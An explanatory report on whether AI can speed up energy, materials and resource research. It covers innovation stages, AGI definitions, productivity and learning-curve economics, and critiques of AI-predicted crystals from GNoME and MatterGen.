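# Using AI to accelerate energy, materials and resource research, and whether it could outpace the rate of technological progress

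## What would it mean for AI to outpace technological progress?

Energy, materials and resource research is the search for better ways to produce and store energy, make materials, grow food, supply clean water and control pollution. It ranges from the chemistry of crystals to the engineering of factories, and much of the world economy depends on it. According to the International Energy Agency (IEA) report *The State of Energy Innovation 2026*, energy spending amounts to as much as 10% of world GDP, and one in ten patents is related to energy.

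Researchers in these fields now use artificial intelligence (AI) to propose new compounds, direct laboratory robots, steer fusion plasmas, help breed crops and design enzymes. Some of this work is many times faster than before, but that does not necessarily speed up technological progress as a whole. A new compound can't lower electricity bills until someone can manufacture it, and an economy can adopt many good inventions without growing any faster.

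One example from energy is the perovskite solar cell. Perovskites are a family of crystals, some of which turn sunlight into electricity very well. In *AI for energy optimisation and innovation*, the IEA expects that a stable, easily manufactured perovskite could speed the arrival of cheaper solar panels that take up less space, but chemists have made fewer than 0.01% of possible perovskites. In materials research, battery makers want a solid electrolyte (the part of a battery that carries ions between the electrodes) to replace today's flammable liquids. Plant breeders look for wheat that keeps its yield in a drought. Water engineers want a desalination membrane that needs less pumping, and pollution control researchers want, among other things, solids that pull carbon dioxide out of exhaust gas and release it again cheaply.

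### From an idea to something people use

An idea in any of these fields has to get through roughly seven stages. Here they are for a new solar-cell material.

| Stage | What happens | Where the work happens |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | A chemist suspects that swapping one ion for another would stop the crystal breaking down in damp air | Digital |
| Computation | Software estimates the stability and light absorption of thousands of variants | Digital |
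| Synthesis or prototype | A laboratory makes the best few and builds cells the size of a thumbnail | Physical |
| Testing | The cells sit through months of heat, damp and light | Physical, with digital analysis |
| Scale-up | Engineers learn to coat full-size panels reliably and at a tolerable cost | Physical, with digital design aids |
| Approval | Certifiers and regulators check safety and durability | Paperwork that rests on physical tests |
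| Deployment | Factories, lenders and installers get the panels onto roofs | Physical |

In real projects, work on a design can lead a scientist to go back and revise the question, as Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) point out in *AI in Science*, an economic account of how AI changes research.

The physical stages are slow. The IEA found that energy technologies such as air conditioning, lithium-ion batteries and solar panels took over 30 years on average to go from invention to first sale, and about 20 more to reach the mass market. In an earlier commentary, *How will artificial intelligence transform energy innovation?* (2024), the agency reckons that finding a new material by computer is less than half of the innovation task. Many promising materials never get through scale-up, the work of turning a laboratory result into reliable, affordable production. Dreves (2025), in *AI Could Help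 Bridge Valley of Death for New Materials*, reports that specialists at a US national laboratory's workshop put this gap at the top of their list of problems.

AI has so far helped most with the digital stages. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), which draws on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, describes ideas as newly abundant and easy to generate, while tests remain slow and costly because cells need time to grow and reactions need time to finish. AI can also speed up physical work. Robots can handle more samples in a day than people can, engineers can test a plant on a virtual copy before building it, and the US government's Genesis Mission aims to connect national laboratories with universities and AI companies. Whether AI could outpace technological progress depends in large part on how much these developments shorten the physical stages.

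### AGI and the period before it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. Published definitions differ in how much they require. Agrawal and colleagues require human-level performance across essentially all tasks, including judgement. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) requires only the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, scored from 0% to 100% using the kinds of cognitive test that psychologists give to people. The difference matters for research because most well-educated adults cannot design a fusion magnet.

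*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects to definitions of this kind, arguing that human cognition is not very general and that the word "cognitive" leaves out physical tasks such as moving about. This omission matters for laboratory science because an AI could count as AGI and still be limited by the time physical steps take, such as waiting for a furnace to cool.

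After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. The AGI Society replied in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man had specified a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. Part of the disagreement comes from confusing breadth with skill. Musser illustrates the difference in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* with pocket calculators, which are superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate.

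AGI, in the sense of AI that can do all cognitive work, requires both breadth and skill, and OpenAI's own figures suggest that its agents do not yet have both. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the agents completed, without human help, an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35% over the same months. The agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a training run, but at 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

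"Before AGI" therefore means the period in which AI does a growing share of research tasks but people still have to do an essential part. Late 2026 fits that description even at the leading AI companies. OpenAI wrote in its September report *Research acceleration* (2026) that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that in November the company still considered humans central to AI development. AI research is a favourable case for automation because nearly all of it happens on computers.

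AI before AGI includes more than narrow tools. A few years ago, AI in science mostly meant models that did one job, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Now there are also AI agents, which are language models with a goal and the means to pursue it. An agent breaks the goal into steps, searches databases, runs specialist models, writes code (including code that operates robots) and corrects some of its own errors. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) describes two extremes, a "Tool World" in which AI only assists and an "Agent World" in which it can replace human workers altogether. The present lies between the two. General agents now do hours of work at a stretch and use the narrow tools themselves, but people direct them and check their results.

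### Three claims about speed

People who say AI is accelerating science may mean that a research step has become quicker, that a particular technology is improving faster than before, or that technological progress in general is speeding up and will continue to. People easily confuse these claims, but each needs its own evidence.

The easiest claim to test is that AI makes a research step faster. The test compares the same task with and without AI, holds the standard of success fixed, and includes the time people spend checking the output. In one well-known case, the microbiologist José Penadés of Imperial College London and his team had spent most of a decade working out how certain drug-resistant bacteria pass on their resistance. According to Google DeepMind, Penadés described the problem to its agent Co-Scientist in 2024, before the team had published. Within two days the agent produced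 five ranked explanations, and the top one matched the team's. That is a striking gain in the speed of forming a hypothesis, but the two days don't include the experiments needed to find out which explanation was true.

Counts of activity are weaker evidence of progress. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, and its researchers were running more experiments than ever. But its computing power had also grown, and OpenAI expects the overall pace of progress to lag behind such figures.

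**A technology could improve faster than its own past trend.** Showing this requires data on the finished product's cost, efficiency or yield over many years, before and after researchers took up AI. The IEA's *How can innovation help secure future battery markets and mineral supplies?* (2025) reports that average battery prices fell by more than 90% between 2010 and 2024, so another steep fall would not by itself show that progress had sped up. Analysts often express such a trend as a learning rate, the percentage fall in a technology's unit cost each time cumulative production doubles. To support the claim, costs would have to fall faster than the old learning rate predicts for years, and for reasons other than cheap raw materials or a subsidy. A comparison with similar technologies whose developers make little use of AI would help a good deal.

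The IEA notes that some analysts expect AI to make today's learning rates look very conservative, while others see it as a way to keep those rates from falling. If the second group is right, AI will have been useful, but costs will follow their usual curve and it would be false to claim that the technology is improving faster than before. Detecting AI's contribution would then require a good estimate of what would have happened without it.

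One meaning of outpacing technological progress is that general progress accelerates and keeps accelerating. Evidence from a single technology can't show this. Researchers would need to measure technology across the whole economy and distinguish one-time gains from continuing ones.

### Measuring an economy's technology

The usual measure is total factor productivity (TFP), the output that growth in labour and capital does not explain. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) defines it as the efficiency with which an economy uses its combined inputs. Statisticians cannot observe TFP directly, so they calculate its growth as a remainder:

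growth of TFP = growth of output − (labour's share of costs × growth of labour) − (capital's share of costs × growth of capital)

Suppose output grows by 3%, labour by 1% and capital by 3%, and that labour accounts for 60% of costs and capital for 40%. Labour contributes 0.6 points of the growth and capital contributes 1.2. The remaining 1.2 points are TFP growth. BLS estimates that productivity contributes about a third of a nation's growth in the long run.

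Because total factor productivity (TFP) is a remainder, it reflects measurement errors and better management as well as better technology. It also misses benefits that have no price, such as cleaner air, so a breakthrough in pollution control could do a lot of good and barely raise TFP.

A rise in TFP can be a level effect or a growth effect. A level effect is a one-time gain in technology, after which improvement continues at the old rate. A growth effect is a lasting rise in the rate itself. For example, if a technology improves by 2% a year, gets a single 10% gain from AI, and then returns to 2%, it stays 10% better than it would have been. That puts it almost five years ahead of schedule, and the lead never grows. The table compares this path with others, using illustrative figures that all start from an index of 100.

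| Path | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year throughout | 122 | 149 | 269 |
| 2% a year, plus a single 10% gain in the first decade | 134 | 163 | 296 |
| 3% a year throughout | 134 | 181 | 438 |
| 2.1% in the first year, then 0.1 points more each year | 129 | 182 | 921 |

After ten years, the single gain and the permanent move to 3% growth have produced the same result. After twenty, steady 3% growth has produced almost the same result as a growth rate that keeps rising. The paths eventually diverge enormously, but no one can tell from an early snapshot which path an economy is on.

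For AI to cause lasting acceleration, TFP growth would have to rise across many industries, stay higher after the one-time gains had ended, and then rise further. Past technologies give little reason to expect this. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, observes that US growth has held at roughly 2% a year for 150 years, through both electrification and the arrival of computers, though he thinks AI could well break the pattern. Agrawal and colleagues would call a doubling of growth from 2% to 4% transformational, but even that would be a growth effect, meaning a higher but steady rate, rather than continuing acceleration.

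### Research productivity

Research productivity, the rate of technological improvement divided by the research effort spent on it, connects laboratory work to these growth rates. In another hypothetical example, if 1,000 researchers once improved a technology by 2% a year and the same improvement now takes 2,000, research productivity has halved.

Agrawal and colleagues treat research productivity as the product of four factors: productivity in generating questions, generating ideas, generating designs and testing. Doubling one factor doubles the total if the others stay the same, but they may not. If AI doubles the output of designs but so many are weak that testing becomes half as productive, total productivity does not change.

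Agrawal and colleagues take their measure from Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found in 2020 that research productivity had been falling in many fields. The measure is demanding because it counts improvement in percentages. A team that raises an index from 100 to 102 in one year, and from 200 to 203 in a later year, has added more in absolute terms the second time, but its percentage gain has fallen from 2% to 1.5%. Agrawal and colleagues concede that absolute output per researcher is arguably the more natural measure, and that ideas in semiconductors may be getting easier to find when measured that way. Sytsma cites a separate argument that about half of the measured decline may come from selection, because the average ability of researchers fell as the profession grew.

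Still, if the decline is even partly real, AI has to offset it before it can speed up progress. An AI that only offset the decline would keep technology improving at its old rate, with fewer extra researchers than it would otherwise have needed.

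## How fast do these technologies improve without AI?

Historical rates of improvement differ enormously between technologies. Transistors have improved by as much as 40% to 50% a year and solar power by about 10%, while nuclear power has often become more expensive. So there is no single baseline for judging whether AI speeds up progress. Each baseline also depends on how quickly factories expand and how many people work on the technology, and both have changed a lot over the decades.

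### Cost, production and time

In 1936 Theodore Wright, an American aircraft engineer, reported that the cost of building an aeroplane fell in a regular way as manufacturers built more of them. His rule has since fitted a number of other technologies fairly well, according to *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017), a paper on how to spread investment across technologies that get cheaper with experience. Wright's law is

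c = c0 · x^(−b)

where c is the cost of one unit, x is cumulative production (everything made so far, as a multiple of the starting amount), c0 is the cost at the start, and b is the experience exponent, which sets how steeply cost falls. Every time x doubles, cost shrinks to 2^(−b) of its previous level, so the learning rate is 1 − 2^(−b). If b is 0.32, a doubling leaves 80% of the cost, which is a learning rate of 20%.

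The formula doesn't include time, so converting a learning rate into an annual trend also requires the growth rate of cumulative production. If, for illustration, cumulative production grows by 25% a year, it doubles roughly every three years, and a 20% learning rate lowers cost by about 7% a year. If production kept growing at that rate, achieving two years' cost reduction in one would require each doubling of production to lower cost as much as two doublings did before. Two falls of 20% leave 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the original cost, so the learning rate would have to rise to 36%.

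The next table gives the annual fall in cost for some other illustrative combinations.

| Learning rate | Production grows 10% a year | Production grows 25% a year | Production grows 56% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.0% | 6.9% | 13.4% |
| 36% | 6.0% | 13.4% | 25.0% |

Faster production growth can lower costs as much as a better learning rate can. The effect of a subsidy that got factories built sooner could therefore be mistaken for a research breakthrough. Slow market growth could also hide a real gain from AI, because a technology with a 36% learning rate in a slow-growing market can get cheaper more slowly than one with a 20% learning rate in a fast-growing market.

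The rival view is a generalised form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage every year regardless of production. The original law described computer chips, whose density doubled at a regular pace. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) describes both Wright's law and Moore's law and adds that they are not necessarily incompatible. If cumulative production grows at a constant percentage rate, Wright's law also gives a fixed percentage fall in cost each year, because each doubling of production takes the same time and cuts cost by the same percentage. When the market fills up and growth slows, Wright's law predicts that cost will fall more slowly, while Moore's law predicts that it will keep falling at the same rate.

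Past data do not settle the matter. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares forecasts from the two laws. The Wright forecasts had an advantage because they used actual production figures from the years they were predicting, but the errors of the two methods were highly correlated. One of the paper's data series, labelled "automotive", shows why learning rates should not be taken too literally. Cost fell by nearly 8% a year while cumulative production grew by less than 3%. Fitting Wright's law to those numbers gives a learning rate of about 86%, and it is hard to believe that experience alone cut costs that much. Much of the fall probably came from other developments over the same period, such as research done elsewhere.

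Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, prefer Wright's law because it fits the intuition that more effort should bring more progress. They treat experience as a proxy for the causes of falling costs, including research, rather than as a cause itself. Experience tends to rise along with those causes and is easier to measure. Some economists have built models that add research spending or patents as separate inputs, but Way and colleagues note that nobody has tested these properly. Anyone forecasting the effect of AI therefore lacks a well-tested equation for how much extra research would lower prices.

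### What the long-run trends look like

Most technologies do not get much cheaper. Way and colleagues divide them into a large group whose costs have stayed roughly flat after adjusting for inflation and a small group whose costs have fallen exponentially for decades.

| Technology | Long-run trend in cost, after inflation |
|---|---|
| Optical fibres, transistors | Improvement of up to 40–50% a year |
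| Solar, wind, batteries | Fall of roughly 10% a year |
| Coal, oil, gas | No clear trend in 140 years |
| Carbon capture and storage | No fall in 50 years of commercial use |
| Nuclear power | Has risen in some cases |

Solar power has become more than a thousand times cheaper since its first commercial use in 1958. Over the past 30 years, the energy it supplies has grown by an average of 44% a year. If cumulative production grew at about the same rate, a cost decline of 10% a year implies a learning rate of about 18%. Battery costs have recently fallen faster than their long-run trend. The IEA reports that they fell by more than 90% between 2010 and 2024, which is at least 15% a year.

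Building more of a technology does not always make it cheaper. Nuclear power spread about as fast in the 1970s as solar and wind have in recent decades, but its costs did not fall. Fossil fuel companies have become far better at finding and extracting deposits, but they have also used up the easy ones, so this progress has only kept prices level. An AI that helped oil geologists could therefore be very valuable without lowering prices.

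Crop yields are a good measure of technological progress because the product hardly changes. In a chapter on agricultural research, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) notes that a bushel of corn from 1920 is comparable to one from 2020, while cars from those two years are not. American farmers harvested about 30 bushels of corn per acre in 1920 and about 170 in 2020. That is more than a fivefold increase, but it averages less than 2% a year.

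Progress in desalination is usefully measured by energy use. A plant that turns half of its seawater into fresh water needs at least about 1 kilowatt-hour per cubic metre of fresh water, however good its membranes are. Plants in the 1970s used many times that minimum, and good modern ones use about 3 kilowatt-hours. Even a perfect design could therefore save only about two-thirds of the energy used by good plants today, so energy use cannot keep falling at its past percentage rate for long. Cheaper equipment and electricity could still lower the price of the water.

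Experts have been bad at predicting the fastest trends. Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections, made by nine modelling teams, of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projection was 2.6% a year and none reached 6%. The actual fall was 15% a year. If today's AI tools had arrived in 2010, anyone comparing the actual fall with those projections would have credited the tools with a large acceleration that happened without them.

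A technology's own record is a better guide, if the forecast includes a margin of error. *Wright meets Markowitz* models each period's change in cost as a step along the experience curve plus a random shock. Way and colleagues use a method of this kind. Researchers had already tested it on about 6,000 forecasts for 50 technologies, each made with only the data available at the time. For forecasts up to 20 years ahead, the errors were about as large as the method had predicted. Costs would have to fall below the forecast range and stay there to show that AI had made a difference.

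If an index that starts at 100 and normally falls 7% a year began falling twice as fast, it would stand at 87 after one year instead of 93, a gap that an ordinary shock could explain. After five years it would stand at 49 instead of 70, which would be much harder to attribute to chance. Recent statistics are needed to tell whether prices and yields have left their trends since 2023.

### More researchers for the same progress

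A rapidly growing research effort underlies many of these steady trends. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) measured how research productivity changed as that effort grew. It expresses effort as an "effective" number of researchers, which is research spending divided by the wage of highly educated workers. Money spent on equipment therefore counts as the number of these workers it could have hired.

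The density of computer chips kept doubling on schedule, but each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. For the US economy as a whole, the effective number of researchers rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, while growth in total factor productivity gradually declined. Research productivity fell by a factor of about 42 over those seven decades, halving roughly every 13 years. For crops such as corn and soybeans, research effort also grew much faster than yields did.

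The agricultural economists Alston and Pardey dispute what this means. In *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?* (2022), they rebuilt the national figures from a different measure of research spending and found a 38-fold fall in growth per unit of research, so they accept that the decline is large. But they object that Bloom and colleagues divide each period's growth by the same period's research, as though a discovery reached every farm at once and then worked forever.

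In the standard models of farm research, a year's research affects productivity over 35 or 50 years. The effect starts at zero, grows, and then shrinks as the results go out of date. This happens because pests and diseases evolve, the climate changes, and better varieties replace old ones. Some research therefore only stops yields from falling. If spending stays constant in these models, new knowledge eventually only replaces what has gone out of date, and productivity stops growing even though the researchers are as good as ever.

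This is a strong objection to the claim that researchers have become less productive, particularly in agriculture. It is much less reassuring about future growth, because farmers have needed more and more research to keep yields rising, whether ideas are getting harder to find or old ideas are wearing out. Given the long lags, AI-assisted crop research done in 2026 may mainly affect harvests many years from now.

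A separate objection is that part of the measured decline may come from changes in who becomes a researcher. If the most able people tend to go into research first, a growing profession has to recruit less able people. Between 1960 and 2017, the share of American workers with a college degree rose from about 10% to 37%, and the research workforce grew with it. *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (Ekerdt and Wu, 2024) estimates that this selection explains about half of the measured decline, which is the estimate Sytsma cites.

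Nobody has a direct measure of ability over that period, so Ekerdt and Wu infer it from earnings, using how widely graduates' pay had spread out and data on people who changed jobs. Researchers who left the field had been earning about 8% less than those who stayed, which suggests that people on the edge of the profession were less able than its average member. From patterns like these, they used a model to estimate that the average researcher's ability fell by 49%. A newer summary of *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, with data to 2021, again puts the fall at half.

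"Half of the decline" is easy to misread. For example, if the number of researchers grows eightfold while technology keeps improving at the same rate, measured research productivity falls to one-eighth. If average ability has halved, true research effort has grown only fourfold and productivity has fallen to one-quarter. The factor of decline is half as large, but ideas have still become four times harder to find. Selection accounts for one of the three halvings in measured productivity.

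The estimate also rests partly on the assumption that college attracts people of higher ability; the data are used only to work out how strongly. Some independent evidence supports the estimate. In a 2026 appendix, Ekerdt and Wu report that scientists and engineers in a younger survey group had lower average test scores than those in an older one, while other workers showed no such difference. Inventors who received their first patent in the 2010s also received over 40% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after adjustment for the year of the patent. But Ekerdt and Wu note that experience could explain part of this gap, especially if each generation has more to learn before it can contribute.

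The explanation matters for long-run growth because researchers' average ability stops falling once research no longer takes a growing share of the workforce, whereas a shortage of easy ideas would persist. Separating the two raises the long-run growth rate in Ekerdt and Wu's model by a factor of 1.85, or about half a percentage point a year in a simple version. If they are right, growth without AI will be faster than the raw figures suggest, and AI's effect should be judged against that higher baseline.

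### From discovery to market

New materials have been especially slow to arrive. Trial and error in the laboratory has often led to development times of 20 years or more, according to *Agentic AI and Machine Learning for Accelerated Materials Discovery and Applications* (Chen, Christakopoulos and colleagues, 2026). The lithium-ion battery is the usual example. It took decades of research, as the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory noted in 2026 when it announced a project to shorten such timelines with AI.

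Several research groups developed the lithium-ion battery in stages. In the 1970s Stanley Whittingham, a chemist at the oil company Exxon, built a rechargeable battery with one electrode of titanium disulfide and another of lithium metal, which was a fire risk. In 1980 John Goodenough's group at Oxford found that using cobalt oxide instead of titanium disulfide gave a much higher voltage. Akira Yoshino in Japan replaced the lithium metal with a safer carbon material in 1985, and Sony put the battery on sale in 1991. Electric cars did not sell in large numbers until the 2010s.

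The length of the wait therefore depends on which events mark its start and end. Goodenough's electrode took 11 years to lead to Sony's first sale, but about 40 years passed between Whittingham's work and a mass market for electric cars. A computer that suggested cobalt oxide in 1975 might have saved five of those years, but Yoshino's part of the problem would still have been unsolved. On the old schedule, a material that an AI proposed in 2023 would reach customers in the 2040s. The lack of such products in 2026 is therefore no evidence that AI has failed, though a long list of candidate materials doesn't show that it has beaten the schedule either.

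### Computers are already in the trend

These baselines all include progress made with the help of computers. Long before today's AI agents, materials scientists used density functional theory (DFT), the standard quantum-mechanical approximation for computing a material's energy from its atomic structure, to identify promising compounds. According to Chen and colleagues, these calculations let researchers screen candidates in bulk, but making and testing the candidates remained the bottleneck.

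Berkeley Lab's Materials Project, an open database of computed properties, went further by automating the simulations. Its associate director, Anubhav Jain, recalls that many people thought this impossible when the project began, because choosing the settings seemed to require too much physical insight. Any contribution these tools made to better batteries and solar cells is already included in the historical rate of improvement. A fair test therefore compares a new AI system with the software it replaces, because comparing it with a chemist working by hand would count the earlier gains twice.

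The record of those earlier tools is a reason for caution. Calculation became cheaper by something like 40% a year, enough to cut its cost more than a millionfold in 30 years, while solar and battery costs kept falling by around 10% a year. Way and colleagues call improvement rates in the fast-moving group "remarkably consistent". The data cannot rule out that cheaper computing kept those rates from slowing as the easy improvements ran out. But the enormous increase in computing power did not, by itself, produce an obvious acceleration in the technologies it helped to design.

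## How does AI find new materials, and how many hold up?

With machine learning, the digital stages of materials research take much less computation than they did with density functional theory (DFT) alone. Software can now propose millions of crystals that nobody has made and estimate in seconds whether each would be stable. Laboratories have tested only a tiny fraction of these proposals, and some of the best-known closely resemble compounds that chemists already knew.

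### How to predict a stable crystal

A crystal consists of a small box of atoms, the unit cell, that repeats in every direction. A computer search for a new crystal usually takes five steps:

1. Software generates a candidate by choosing the elements, their proportions and the position of each atom in the unit cell. The traditional method is to take a known crystal and swap one element for a similar one.
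2. A model shifts the atoms until the forces on them balance, which chemists call relaxing the structure, and predicts the energy of the result.
3. The software compares this energy with the energies of competing substances that contain the same elements.
4. Filters remove candidates with unsuitable properties. A battery electrolyte, for example, must let ions through but block electrons.
5. DFT recalculates the energies and properties of the remaining candidates more accurately.

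Each electron in a crystal repels all the others, so exact calculations are possible only for the smallest systems. DFT makes the problem much easier by working with the density of electrons at each point in space. But nobody knows the exact formula for one part of the electrons' energy, so chemists use one of several approximate formulas, called functionals. Lookman, Liu and Gao (2026), in *Materials Informatics*, report that early DFT calculations took hours per structure on a supercomputer, while machine-learning models can predict a property in seconds.

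The third step produces the energy above hull, which most searches rely on. It is how far a compound's computed energy lies above that of the most stable mixture of competing substances. Suppose elements A and B form one known compound, AB. Chemists measure its energy relative to the pure elements, so A and B are both at zero, and AB is at −0.60 electronvolts (eV) per atom. A model then generates a new compound, A₃B, with an energy of −0.27 eV per atom.

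A₃B has a lower energy than the pure elements, so it would not fall apart into them. However, its four atoms could also separate into one unit of AB and two atoms of A:

energy of the mixture = (2 × −0.60 + 2 × 0) ÷ 4 = −0.30 eV per atom

energy above hull = −0.27 − (−0.30) = 0.03 eV per atom

On a graph of energy against composition, the hull is the line that joins the most stable substances. A₃B lies 0.03 eV, or 30 millielectronvolts (meV), above this line, so it could lower its energy by decomposing. If its energy were −0.32 eV, A₃B would lie 20 meV below the line and become part of a new hull.

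A new compound on the hull can make an older one unstable. If chemists already knew a compound A₂B with an energy of −0.41 eV, it would be stable against a mixture of A and AB, which has −0.40 eV at that composition. But the new A₃B has an energy of −0.32 eV, and a mixture of A₃B and AB would have about −0.413 eV at the same composition, which would put A₂B 3 meV above the hull. A compound described as stable is therefore stable only against the competitors that someone has already calculated.

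Compounds above the hull can still exist. Diamond is slightly less stable than graphite at ordinary pressure, but it persists because its atoms cannot easily rearrange into graphite. Schlesinger and Bartel (2026) cite a finding that only about half of the materials in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), a catalogue of crystals from experiments, are stable by this test. A search that accepts only compounds on the hull will therefore miss some real materials, but a looser limit lets in more compounds that nobody can make.

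### What the AI tools replace

A graph neural network can do the first check of stability. It represents a crystal as a graph in which each atom is a node and links join atoms that lie close together. Each atom starts with a list of numbers that represents its element. The network updates each list several times using the lists of neighbouring atoms, then combines all the lists to estimate the crystal's energy. Developers train the network by adjusting its internal settings until its estimates match DFT results.

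A machine-learned interatomic potential predicts the total energy and the force on every atom, so software can use it to relax a structure or simulate atoms in motion. Developers used to fit a separate potential to each material, but universal potentials now cover most of the periodic table. They are especially useful for battery research, because DFT simulations of moving ions are usually limited to hundreds of atoms and hundreds of picoseconds (trillionths of a second).

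Diffusion models generate new candidate crystals. Developers scramble known crystals step by step, changing the elements, the positions of the atoms and the shape of the unit cell, and train a network to reverse each step. The trained model starts with a random arrangement and refines it into a plausible crystal. After extra training on crystals of known stiffness or magnetism, users can steer the model toward a chosen value of either property.

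*A generative model for inorganic materials design* (Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues, 2025) compared Microsoft's MatterGen, a generative model, with older methods on combinations of five elements. MatterGen did better with 10,240 samples than element swapping did with about 70,000 or random search with 600,000.

| Tool | What it replaces | Typical saving |
|---|---|---|
| Graph neural network | DFT in the first check of stability | Seconds per structure instead of hours |
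| Interatomic potential | DFT in relaxing structures and simulating moving atoms | Several orders of magnitude in computing time |
| Diffusion model | Swapping elements in known crystals, or random search | 7 to 60 times fewer samples in the five-element test |

A whole search speeds up by less than these figures suggest, because researchers still use DFT to check the best candidates.

### GNoME's 381,000 crystals

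The largest early demonstration was GNoME (graph networks for materials exploration), which Google DeepMind announced in November 2023. According to *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023), the team first trained a network on about 69,000 materials from the Materials Project, then generated candidates by altering known crystals, more than a billion in all. Ten versions of the network estimated each candidate's energy, and the spread of their estimates indicated how uncertain they were. The team then checked the most promising candidates with DFT.

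The team added the DFT results to the training data, retrained the networks and began again. This is a form of active learning, which means using a model to choose the calculation or experiment likely to be most useful next. Over six rounds, the share of selected structures that DFT confirmed as stable rose from less than 6% to more than 80%. The average error in predicted energy fell from 21 to 11 meV per atom. A separate set of networks, which received only a chemical formula, reached a success rate of 33%, compared with 1% in earlier work.

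GNoME produced 2.2 million structures that were stable compared with those already in the databases. Other new structures then displaced most of them from the hull, as A₃B displaced A₂B, leaving 381,000. These raised the total number of computationally stable crystals from 48,000 to 421,000. The company's announcement, *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* (Merchant and Cubuk, 2023), described the 381,000 as stable materials that "could power future technologies".

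Experimental chemists had made 736 of the predicted structures without using GNoME's list. This is good evidence that the method can identify real compounds, since the candidates came from 2021 copies of databases. It is not evidence that GNoME helped anyone find a material.

Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), two chemists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, were much less impressed. In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*, they argue that a predicted material should be credible, new and useful. They looked through 250 entries from a published subset and ten random ones from the full list, and found nothing strikingly new. All ten random entries had close counterparts in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD).

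Many of GNoME's entries looked new only because the software had arranged the atoms too neatly. One contains terbium and samarium, whose ions have the same charge and nearly the same size. GNoME gives each element its own positions, but in a real crystal the ions would almost certainly scatter at random over the same positions, which chemists call disorder. With the ions mixed, the structure would match that of a known lanthanum compound.

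Cheetham and Seshadri also counted more than 18,000 entries with promethium, actinium or protactinium, which are radioactive and extremely scarce. Another 23,529 contained technetium, neptunium or plutonium. Together, the two groups make up about 11% of the list. In 404 Media's *Is Google's AI Actually Discovering 'Millions of New Materials?'*, Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, pointed to a predicted compound with the formula H₂O₁₁, which he thought most high-school students would recognise as wrong.

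Google DeepMind told 404 Media that it stood by all the paper's claims and that placing different elements in known structures was part of the design. Ekin Dogus Cubuk, one of GNoME's lead researchers, later accepted in a 2025 *Nature* feature that many of the ordered structures would probably turn out to be disordered. He described the tool as a guide to compounds that deserve further study. Google DeepMind also told *Nature* that GNoME's structures had helped chemists make several previously unknown caesium compounds.

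Some critics called for the GNoME paper to be retracted because many of its supposedly new crystals were duplicates, according to *AI makes mistakes with duplicate structures that haunt crystallography databases*, a news story from late 2025. AI did not create this problem, since databases of experimental structures also contain near-duplicates, as IUCr's *Duplicate dilemma* discusses. But AI can add entries much faster than people can check them.

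Cheetham and Seshadri did find the proposed compositions credible and the general approach sound. GNoME is still a real achievement because it makes predicting which compositions might be stable much faster. However, its results do not support the claim of an almost tenfold increase in known materials, because most of the new entries are untested and an unknown but probably large number are variations on known compounds.

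### MatterGen and a compound from 1971

GNoME mainly produced a list of materials to search through. MatterGen instead lets a researcher start with the property they want, for example by requesting a magnet without scarce elements. The Microsoft team trained it on 607,683 crystals with up to 20 atoms in the unit cell.

Zeni and colleagues used DFT to check 1,024 of MatterGen's structures and counted 75% as stable. They allowed a structure to lie up to 100 meV per atom above the hull, a looser limit than GNoME's, so the invented A₃B would have passed. Only 3% lay below the hull of known compounds. However, MatterGen also generated more than 2,000 structures that experimenters had already made but that were missing from its training data, which suggests that many of its proposals are chemically reasonable.

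To test MatterGen in the laboratory, the team used it to generate crystals at each of four target values of bulk modulus, a measure of how strongly a solid resists compression. It generated 8,192 candidates for each value, or 32,768 in all. Software filters reduced them to 75, and experts chose four to make. The synthesis worked for one of the four, TaCr₂O₆, an oxide of tantalum and chromium.

The target for this compound was 200 gigapascals (GPa). The highest of four measurements implied 169 GPa, about 16% below the target, and the average implied 158 GPa, 21% below. The team preferred the highest value because the powder sample probably contained gaps. The tantalum and chromium atoms were also disordered, whereas MatterGen had predicted an ordered arrangement.

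In *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, the chemist Mikkel Juelsholt (2026) argues that the compound was not new. He identifies it as a disordered tantalum chromium oxide first reported in 1971. That oxide was in the reference data the team used to check for novelty, and three ordered versions of it were in the training data.

Tantalum makes up a third of the metal atoms in the predicted compound and half in the old one, but chemists already knew that the proportions in these oxides can vary continuously while the structure stays the same. When Juelsholt reanalysed the team's X-ray data, he found that tantalum made up about 43% of the metal atoms, closer to the old compound than to the prediction. He attributes the difference to an error in the original analysis, which set the atoms' thermal motion to zero, a physical impossibility. He acknowledges that his own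 figure may also be off, because the team did not fully describe its X-ray instrument.

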